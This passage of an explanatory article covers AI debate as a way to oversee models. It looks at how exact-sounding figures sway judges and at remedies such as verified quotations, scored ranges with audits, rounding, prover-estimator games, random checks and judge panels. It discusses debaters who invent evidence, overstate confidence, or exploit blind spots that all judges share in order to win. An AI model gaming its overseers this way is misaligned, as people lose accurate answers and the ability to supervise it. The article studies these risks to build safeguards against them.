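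With the quotation tool in place, making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, they point out, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is correct.

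The same software could search the hospital records for "37.4%", but a match would show only that the figure appears somewhere in them. Suppose the 64 hospitals are the same size and together had 1,000 readmissions before the treatment and 740 after, or about 16 per hospital before and 12 after. With numbers this small, around a third of the hospitals would show a fall of more than 37.4% by chance alone, even if the treatment worked equally well everywhere. Debater A could therefore cite genuine figures from those hospitals throughout a debate.

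A stricter program would recalculate the figure. Debater A would have to name the hospitals, the period and the formula behind "37.4%", and the program would verify only a figure that covers what the question asks about, here 1 − 740/1,000, or 26%. Someone would have to decide beforehand which calculation answers the question. If the readmission rate fell from 10% to 7.4%, for example, "26%" and "2.6 percentage points" both correctly describe the fall. The program also needs a document to work from, and a figure a model remembers from training doesn't come with one.

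Labeling unverified figures may not be enough, since some AI judges in the 2024 experiments gave weight to unverified quotations despite their instructions. Deleting the figures would be safer. A citation that nobody checks is a weaker safeguard than a label. Rahman and colleagues told their debaters to attach a source link to each piece of evidence and listed statistics among the good kinds of evidence, but their judges could not open the links.

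### When a few checks are worse than none

Checking only a few claims can make a judge less accurate. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The debaters had a page-long description of each continent. The judge could not see the descriptions, but it could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the debaters' claims, which were answered by another model that had the descriptions. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

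| Questions the judge could ask | Larger judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | Smaller judge (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The 0.0% comes from 39 debates, and each of the other percentages comes from 318. With two questions, the larger judge got about 30 debates wrong instead of 6. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that thorough checking solves the problem, because a judge that asked no questions would average fewer than one error in 39 debates.

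The experimenter read the debates that judges had decided correctly when they could not ask questions but wrongly when they could. In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the model answering its questions said the statement was false. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty of 200 weight units of iron "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but no dispute. The model should have replied that the text did not address this, but it answered "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and then trusted that debater's whole case.

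Both mistakes could easily happen with statistics. If debater A says "readmissions fell by 37.4% across 64 hospitals", a judge might check the number of hospitals, find it correct, and believe the rest. If debater B says "readmissions fell by 26% over 18 months" and the records cover 17 months, a check of the whole sentence would return "no", although the 26% is right. It would probably help to split such sentences into single claims and to let each debater choose which of the opponent's claims to check. B would then pick the 37.4% instead of the number of hospitals. Nobody appears to have tested either change.

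### Ranges scored against the truth

Debaters could also have to give a range for each quantity, with a penalty if the range turns out to be wrong. A suitable penalty is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe among other ways to score forecasts:

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the range misses the truth)

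L and U are the ends of the range, and α is the chance the speaker allows of the true value falling outside it. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. Lower scores are better. If the true fall is 26%, debater A's "37% to 38%" is 1 point wide and misses by 11 points, so it scores 1 + 10 × 11 = 111. B's "20% to 30%" is 10 points wide and contains the true value, so it scores 10. Widening a range also raises its score, but even "0% to 100%" would score 100, which is better than A's 111.

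The score encourages honest ranges. Raising the top of an 80% range by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten if the truth lies beyond it. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that the truth lies above the range is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side, as an honest 80% range should. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

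A debater also wants to win, though, and auditors can score a range only if they know the answer. They would have to audit a share of the questions, for instance by obtaining the hospital records after the debate. Suppose an overstated range raises the debater's chance of winning by g and adds D points to its expected interval score. If each point costs the debater a fraction λ of the reward for a win, overstatement stops paying once the audited share is greater than

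g / (λ × D)

Suppose a 100-point penalty cancels out one win, so that λ is 0.01. A's range scores 101 points worse than B's. If giving that range raised A's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, the average effect that Liu and colleagues found for rhetorical devices, auditors would have to check 0.086 / (0.01 × 101), or 8.5% of questions (about one in twelve).

Subtler overstatement is harder to deter. Suppose a debater thinks the fall is equally likely to be anywhere between 18.75% and 31.25%. Its honest 80% range is then "20% to 30%". The gains in the table are invented.

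| Range the debater states | Expected interval score | Gain in chance of winning | Share of questions to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% (honest) | 11.25 | none | none |
| 21% to 29% | 12.05 | 1 point | 125%, which is impossible |
| 24.5% to 25.5% | 27.45 | 8.6 points | 53% |

Trimming one point from each end hardly changes the expected score, so at this penalty even auditing every question would not stop it. A penalty five times as heavy would reduce the two shares to 25% and 11%. If judges reward each bit of extra narrowness, debaters will gain from some trimming at any penalty, but heavier penalties and more audits keep it small.

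The rule also conflicts with assigned sides. A cannot defend "more than 30%" with the range "20% to 30%". If that range always loses and "37% to 38%" wins half the time, overstating raises A's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, and auditors must check about half of all questions to deter it. Letting debaters choose their answers, as in the original 2018 proposal, would avoid this conflict. Audits also fail if debaters can tell which questions auditors will check. Nobody appears to have tried audits in debate training, so the audit rates here come from calculation rather than experiment. Showing judges the audit results might also help, since people trust confident advisors less after learning that those advisors were wrong.

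### Do people trust a range?

Most of the evidence suggests that a rule requiring ranges would not backfire by making debaters look incompetent to judges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, in which people read news-style texts that expressed uncertainty in words or as numerical ranges. Some texts were about contested subjects such as immigration and climate change. Numerical uncertainty had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

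*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Adding a range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it did not change their trust in the source.

Averages like these can hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier research on environmental health risks, in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information, while women with more education were more accepting of the interval.

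Because the judge in a debate compares two sources, a small loss of trust could matter if only the honest side gives a range. Requiring ranges from both sides removes that difference, but the judge may still prefer the narrower one, as most of Yaniv and Foster's participants did even when they knew it was wrong. The rule therefore depends on the audits to penalize false narrow ranges.

### Rounding every figure

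Under the simplest rule, software would round both debaters' figures, say to the nearest five percentage points, before the judge sees them. Debater A's "37.4%" would become "35%" and debater B's "26.0%" would become "25%", so neither would look more exact. No debate experiment has tested this. Research on anchoring suggests that rounding would help a little if judges treat exactness as a sign of knowledge, and would do almost nothing otherwise.

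Rounding always discards information, but sometimes that information is worth little. If readmissions fall from 1,000 to 740 after a treatment, the recorded drop is exactly 26%, but the treatment's effect in similar hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 33%, assuming each readmission is an independent event. A decimal place adds nothing useful to an estimate that uncertain, and rounding to the nearest five percentage points loses little.

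The loss is serious when the answer is close to the threshold. Any fall between 27.5% and 32.5% becomes "30%", so the judge can no longer tell whether it was more than 30%. Rounding can also make an honest debater look inconsistent. Suppose B correctly reports 740 readmissions after the treatment, 370 in each half of the hospitals. Rounded to the nearest fifty, the total becomes 750 and each half becomes 350, so the halves no longer add up to the total. Such mismatches would ruin debates in which an opponent traces a false total to a single hospital. A better rule might round only the figures in the summary that the judge reads, and keep the exact ones for the opponent and the checking software.

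Debaters could also work around the rule. A could raise its figure from 37.4% to 37.5%, which rounds to 40%. It could also write "three patients in eight", or use decimals for a different quantity that the software does not recognise. Rounding also does not stop debaters from giving extreme figures.

### Probabilities as bets

In ordinary debate, a debater who claims to be 95% sure risks nothing if no one checks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which probabilities are bets. They designed it to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. A prover makes and defends a claim, and an estimator only assigns probabilities.

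1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward that tends to be larger when the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
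4. The rules work out what those probabilities imply for the larger claim. If they differ from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains at the estimator's expense. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level, the prover supplies the evidence for the remaining claim without seeing the rest of the debate, and the human judge rules on it.

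The payoff in the final step is

prover's gain = s × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the remaining claim is that there were 626 readmissions after the treatment, which would make the fall 37.4%. The estimator says 30%, the prover says "too low", and the records show 740, so the judge finds the claim false. The prover's gain is 1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.3. If it had said "too high", it would have gained 0.3, so the estimator would have done better with a lower probability. Writing "30.4%" instead of "30%" has no persuasive effect here, because the payoff depends only on how close the probability is to the judge's ruling.

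Suppose A gives readmission counts for four groups of hospitals, and both sides know that exactly one count is wrong but not which. In ordinary debate, B must pick one count to attack and will pick a correct one three times out of four. An estimator can instead assign each count a 75% chance of being right and assign a 0% chance to all four being right. To gain on average, the prover would have to know which of the 75% figures is too high or too low. If it picks at random, its average gain is zero.

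Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward, and that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a prover that is often wrong below that minimum. The honest prover's guarantee holds only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

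Their example is whether most studies find that a drug works. If 40 of 60 studies do, 10 of those 40 would have to be bad to remove the majority. That could happen every time if each of the 40 had a one-in-four chance of being bad, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 60 studies to be sound, it could fail every time even if each study had only a one-in-sixty chance of being bad, so ρ would be 60.

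A figure just above a threshold tends to make an argument unstable. With 1,000 readmissions before the treatment, a fall of 30.1% means 699 afterwards and a fall of 29.9% means 701, so the answer depends on two readmissions. The protocol would tend to reject this argument even if it were correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the method less useful for questions that need exact figures.

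The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. If ρ is 4, three levels take about 64 debates and six take about 4,096. Under the theoretical bound, the estimator's compute also rises about eightfold for each extra claim in a split, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

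The proof also assumes that the judge's final ruling is correct. If the judge is more likely to accept "626" than "about 600", regardless of what is in the records, the estimator will learn to predict the judge's biased rulings instead of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems still to solve. But the protocol does narrow the dispute to a single count, which may be easy for the judge to look up.

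### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game and found that they barely learned. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model, and debated questions about long reading passages. Larger commercial models ruled on the final claims. The estimator was trained to reduce the gap between its probabilities and those rulings, and the prover was trained by reinforcement learning.

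After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the larger ones, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

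Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can reward honesty in theory while giving models too weak a signal to learn from. They say that their results do not refute the theory, but also that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. The second claim goes further than their evidence, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, the final rulings were noisy, and the prover often failed to break a claim into sensible parts. The paper's summary says that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover's behaviour hardly changed, so it probably didn't learn to cheat either. The experiment also had no hidden flaws for a prover to exploit and did not examine numeric claims separately. It does show that asking a model for probabilities doesn't make them informative.

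### Repeated small checks by a person

A person could instead ignore how convincing a claim sounds and accept it only after it has passed enough small checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how many checks are enough when two things can go wrong. A false claim may pass a check that the person carries out correctly, with a probability of at most q. And the person may carry out a check wrongly, but gets it right with a probability of at least c. If every botched check lets the claim through, then:

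chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after n passes. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least cⁿ, provided that the AI always supplies what the check needs. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but gives them more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

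In the readmissions dispute, A could support "37.4%" with a count for each of the 64 hospitals. A's counts after the treatment add up to 626 instead of 740, so 114 readmissions are missing. If the hospitals are the same size, they had about 12 readmissions each, and A must have falsified at least 10 counts even if it reported zero for each. A person who looks up the record of a randomly chosen hospital therefore has at least a 10 in 64 chance of finding a false count, which makes q equal to 54/64. The table shows how many checks keep the risk of accepting A's claim below 5%.

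| How often the person does a check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 99% | 18 | 83% |
| 99.5% | 18 | 91% |

A fairly careful person who makes one mistake in 20 checks could reject most true claims. A second person could repeat any failed check before the claim is rejected, which would save many true claims but also give false ones another chance. Random checks are also a poor way to find a single false count. Because picks can repeat, even someone who never made a mistake would need 191 checks, and would do better to read all 64 records once.

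Small checks can still be better than one large one. In the paper's example, a person checks the result of a matrix multiplication, with targets of at most 5% for accepting a false result and 10% for rejecting a true one. The paper assumes that redoing the whole calculation takes so much concentration that the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a false result could be as high as 6.2%. Five quick randomised tests with the same total effort lower that risk to 3.3% and reject a true result at most 8.9% of the time, which meets both targets. But these numbers depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full calculation were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets.

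The person, not the AI, must control what gets checked. In the hospital example, the person lists the hospitals before the conversation starts and picks which ones to check at random. The person can also follow up anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of all checks is random. If that share is half, each check has at least a 5 in 64 chance of exposing A's counts, even if the follow-ups catch nothing. Ordinary web searches, like those in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, don't guarantee a minimum chance of exposing false figures.

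The method has not been tested with people. The paper's simulations used a language model in place of the person, so they can't measure how often people misread a hospital record or lose concentration by the eighteenth check. The method's guarantees also cover only the claim under review. If A correctly claims that readmissions fell by 37.4% at 20 selected hospitals, every check will pass, but the judge will still know little about the other 44.

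## What can make the judges themselves harder to sway?

Judges can commit to an estimate before they hear a figure, follow a fixed procedure for questioning it, practise on debates with known answers, or vote as a panel. Each method has some support, but no published study seems to have tested any of them against exact figures in a debate. All of them are less effective when every judge has the same weakness.

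### A first estimate before any figure

Judges who write down an estimate before the debate limit the harm that bad advice can do, because people usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice. This protection is only partial, since participants in the experiment by Sah and colleagues also made a first estimate, yet without feedback they followed confident advisors almost completely.

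How much protection it gives depends on the distance between the estimate and the advice. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. But the absolute distance they moved kept growing as the advice got further away. A debater can therefore gain by exaggerating, even if the judge becomes more sceptical. Suppose the judge first guesses 20%. If debater A says "37.4%" and the judge gives it a weight of 0.34, the estimate rises to 26% and A loses. If A says "60%" and the weight falls to 0.28, the estimate rises to 31.2% and A wins. (Both weights are invented.)

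People who received advice close to their own estimate often didn't change it, but they became more confident. A judge who first guessed 35% might hear "37.4%", stay at 35% and feel more certain. A study that measured only the weight of advice would record zero and miss the added confidence.

Making a first estimate hurts the judge's accuracy when the advice is good. If the judge starts at 35% and gives B's correct 26% a weight of 0.3, the judge ends at 32.3% and wrongly sides with A. In the first experiment in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), students estimated distances between European capitals. During practice, their estimates were off by 64% on average and their advisors' by 43%, mainly because the advisors made fewer wild guesses. Someone who clings to a first estimate loses much of the benefit of better advice, and the loss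 is greater in debate, where the debaters may know far more than the judge.

AI judges may also do better if they work out their own answer before reading the debate. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues analyzed, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. The stronger judges leaned this way in every format except the one where they saw no argument and had to work out the answer themselves. That doesn't show what would happen if a judge worked alone first and then read the debate, but it would be easy to try.

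Judges can also decide too soon. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, 8% of the debates that judges got wrong were ones they had ended immediately after changing their mind. The researchers suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any such change of mind, or paying judges more for being right. An extra round would also give B time to respond to the "37.4%" figure.

### Arguing against the figure

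Warning people about anchoring seems to do little, as Röseler's replications found. Giving them a specific task may work better. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts why a suggested price might be wrong, and the price then had less influence on their valuations. Psychologists call this technique considering the opposite.

In the readmissions debate, the judge could write down one reason why 37.4% might be too high and one why 26% might be too low, and so have to question both figures, not only the more exact one. This could still backfire if the judge can't think of an objection and takes that as support for the figure, as several of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did with an AI's answers.

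A checklist gives the judge more to go on. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), proposed scripts and checklists to help courtroom judges deliberate instead of trusting their first impressions. A version for debates about quantities might ask:

- Who counted the readmissions, and in which hospitals?
- What were the counts before and after?
- Do the debater's figures agree with each other?
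- Would the verdict change if the figure were rounded?

There is a little evidence that judges who look for inconsistencies are harder to sway. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that only two of the eight judges who relied on inconsistencies chose the side with the rhetorical device, compared with 63% of the others. If those eight had been no different from the other judges, a result that low would occur about one time in 30, but the researchers compared several kinds of reason, which makes a chance result more likely. People who look for inconsistencies may also be more careful judges in general.

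Looking for flaws in the argument may help more than looking for bias. Judges whose explanations mentioned a flaw in the reasoning chose the side with the device 47% of the time (9 of 19), while those who alluded to a bias chose it 62% of the time (8 of 13), about as often as judges who mentioned neither. These groups are very small too. A consistency check catches only careless inventions. If A made up figures of 1,000 readmissions before the treatment and 626 after, the check would miss it because the arithmetic is correct.

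### Practice and expertise

In an experiment by Sah and colleagues, feedback helped people tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. Developers could likewise train judges with feedback on debates about questions with known answers. But if exact figures come from the correct side 80% of the time in those debates, judges will learn to trust them, and a debater trained to win will benefit from that trust.

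Judges would also be slow to learn that a claim's exactness is no guide to whether it is right. Someone keeping a tally would need roughly 200 practice debates to distinguish reliably between a cue that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, so it would be simpler to show judges a completed tally.

People also learn from advice without being told the correct answers. In 2025 experiments by Schultze and colleagues, receiving advice improved people's first estimates on later questions, especially when the advice was good. They did not need to know how accurate the advisor was. In the first experiment, some of the 197 students had the same advisor for 20 questions, others had a randomly drawn advisor for each question, and a third group had none, so that the researchers could distinguish the effect of advice from that of practice.

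The researchers point out that someone with a single poor advisor might instead pick up that advisor's errors. This is a problem for the first-estimate method, because a judge who has heard inflated figures in a hundred debates may start the next one with an inflated guess that is no longer independent of the debaters. Using several debaters might reduce the problem, but not if they are copies of one model.

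Expertise helps judges only narrowly. Car salespeople resisted over-precise prices while mechanics did not, but a short rationale was enough to win the salespeople over. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and the limits of expert verification as separate bottlenecks in supervising AI. Hiring experts eases the verification problem until AI systems do work that experts can't check unaided, but it doesn't necessarily reduce bias.

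### What panels have achieved

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of AI models on debates about science and technology. In plain voting, the majority decides. In weighted voting, each vote is weighted by the judge's stated confidence, so one judge at 90 out of 100 can outvote two at 40. Other panels discussed the debate before giving final answers. The table shows some of the results.

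| Panel | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, plain vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People with two AI models, discussion | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Seven copies of one AI model, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | no discussion |
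| Seven copies of one AI model, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven AI judges from mixed models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Weighted voting by people did best. Its rise in accuracy of almost 20 points was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but most of it came from the debate. The researchers recombined the verdicts of people from the single-judge and discussion trials rather than using separate voting groups. Individually, those people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Plain voting added about one point to that figure, and weighted voting added about four, bringing it to 65.3%. The percentages are consistent with 72 group decisions, which gives the 65.3% a margin of error of about 11 points.

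Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often. In this trial they were, with accuracy rising from 61.3% for all verdicts to 75.0% for the roughly one in four with a confidence of at least 85. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If an exact figure both changes judges' votes and makes them more confident, weighting will amplify the figure's effect.

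No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges from before the debate to the end, and going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. The design partly explains this, because the researchers told each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic and gave the false belief a one-vote majority in half of the panels. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven by six points (p = 0.006), but half of that gain only made up for a small drop after the debate.

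Judges were also more likely to change their answer during discussion when they were outnumbered. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of the minority changed their answer, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

In these uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, although they had been more confident beforehand. The rates were 25.8% for correct minorities and 17.7% for incorrect ones in panels of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. In mixed panels, correct minorities gave way less often than incorrect ones, at 18.7% against 25.8% with three judges and 11.1% against 27.8% with seven. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Carro and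 colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges, but also that the judges may have held more firmly to the false beliefs they had been given. Mixed panels differed in both the models and the personas assigned to them, so it is unclear which helped.

Two other papers give further reasons for judges to vote before discussing, or instead of it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests, as an untested explanation for poor results, that AI judges who deliberate may organise the whole discussion around the first persuasive argument, whether or not it is accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, no group that discussed did better than its strongest member working alone.

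### Why a shared bias defeats voting

Majority voting works when judges make different mistakes. Seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict by majority 71% of the time. If an exact figure supporting the wrong answer lowers each judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 39% of the time. The panel is then less accurate than any single member, because majority voting amplifies whichever way the individual judges lean.

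A panel's majority vote is more accurate than a single judge only if each judge is right more than 50% of the time. Rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points in the detective debates. A shift of that size would lower judges who start at 60% accuracy to 51.4%, and a panel of seven would still be right 53% of the time. Judges who start at 51.5%, as the people in that experiment did, would fall to 42.9%, and a panel of seven to 35%.

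A cue that helps the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others makes judges err together. The effect on a panel of K judges is

variance of the panel's average error = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here ε is the chance that a judge is wrong, and the average error is the share of the panel that gets a particular debate wrong. The variance measures how much that share varies from one debate to the next. The correlation ρ is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are always wrong about the same debates. With ε = 0.4 and seven judges, the variance is 0.034 if ρ is 0 and 0.096 if ρ is 0.3. The second figure is what two or three independent judges would produce. Adding more judges never brings the variance below ε(1 − ε)ρ.

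For AI judges, ρ can be high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The formula above then gives a ρ of about 0.44. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

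Larger panels can even make verdicts less accurate. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time without a cue, 75% of the time when the cue favors the right side, and 45% of the time when it favors the wrong side, and that the cue favors each side half the time.

| Judges | Cue on the right side | Cue on the wrong side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| 7 | 93% | 39% | 66% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 16% | 58% |

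The panel of 101 does worse than one judge, since it follows the cue almost every time.

More careful averaging can limit the effect of one faulty judge, but it doesn't help when the same figure has swayed the whole panel. A single faulty judge can distort an ordinary average without limit. *RoPoLL*, a method for combining AI judges' scores, addresses this and tolerates failures in up to half the panel. The same idea works for human estimates. If five judges put the fall in readmissions at 24%, 25%, 26%, 27% and 60%, the mean is 32.4% but the median is 26%. But if A's figure has pulled all five estimates above 30%, the median will be above 30% too.

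In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris adds that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. The talk proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but it can amplify errors they share. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes the case for juries and, according to Carro and colleagues, argues that they must withstand the worst claims an opponent could steer them to, not just typical ones. The experiments by Carro and colleagues don't test this, because their debaters argued fixed, assigned statements. Training a debater against a jury would reward it for exploiting weaknesses that all the jurors share, since those win the most votes.

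Choosing different kinds of judges is one way to make their errors less correlated. Another, apparently untried, would be to give half the panel a version of the debate with rounded figures. Exact figures could then sway only the other half, and a consistent gap between the two halves' verdicts would reveal the bias.

### Planning for errors that remain

Some bias will survive all of this, so a debate protocol may need to give safe answers even when the judge is systematically wrong about some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sketches how. The starting assumption is that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. (Irving leaves errors whose location is known to other methods, and a taste for exact figures could become one of those once someone has measured it.)

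In the sketch, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up even if that share of the answers is wrong. Suppose her argument for the 26% fall depends on one answer, about the total in the hospital records. Bob can overrule that answer and win. If insurance claims and a patient register also support 26%, he has to overrule three answers, which uses more of his allowance.

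Bob cannot list in advance every answer he would overrule. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, for each question, whether to reject the judge's answer. Sampling other questions shows whether the copy rejects too many answers. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal beforehand, and Irving doesn't have a full solution to that.

A harder problem is deciding what "all questions" covers. An exact figure might mislead a judge on only 2% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could make such questions half of those the judge sees. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then guarantee very little about the judge's accuracy in debates.

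Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One was that nobody can verify ε by experiment, because many important questions have no known answers to compare the judge's with. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which gives some idea of the error rate if the mix of questions is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving said this second option was not "amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

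Dai's other objection was that the rulings relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every one of them. In the readmissions case, he could reject the hospital records, the insurance claims and the register and still be far below his limit. Alice would then lose even if her claim were true. Irving's reply did not address this.
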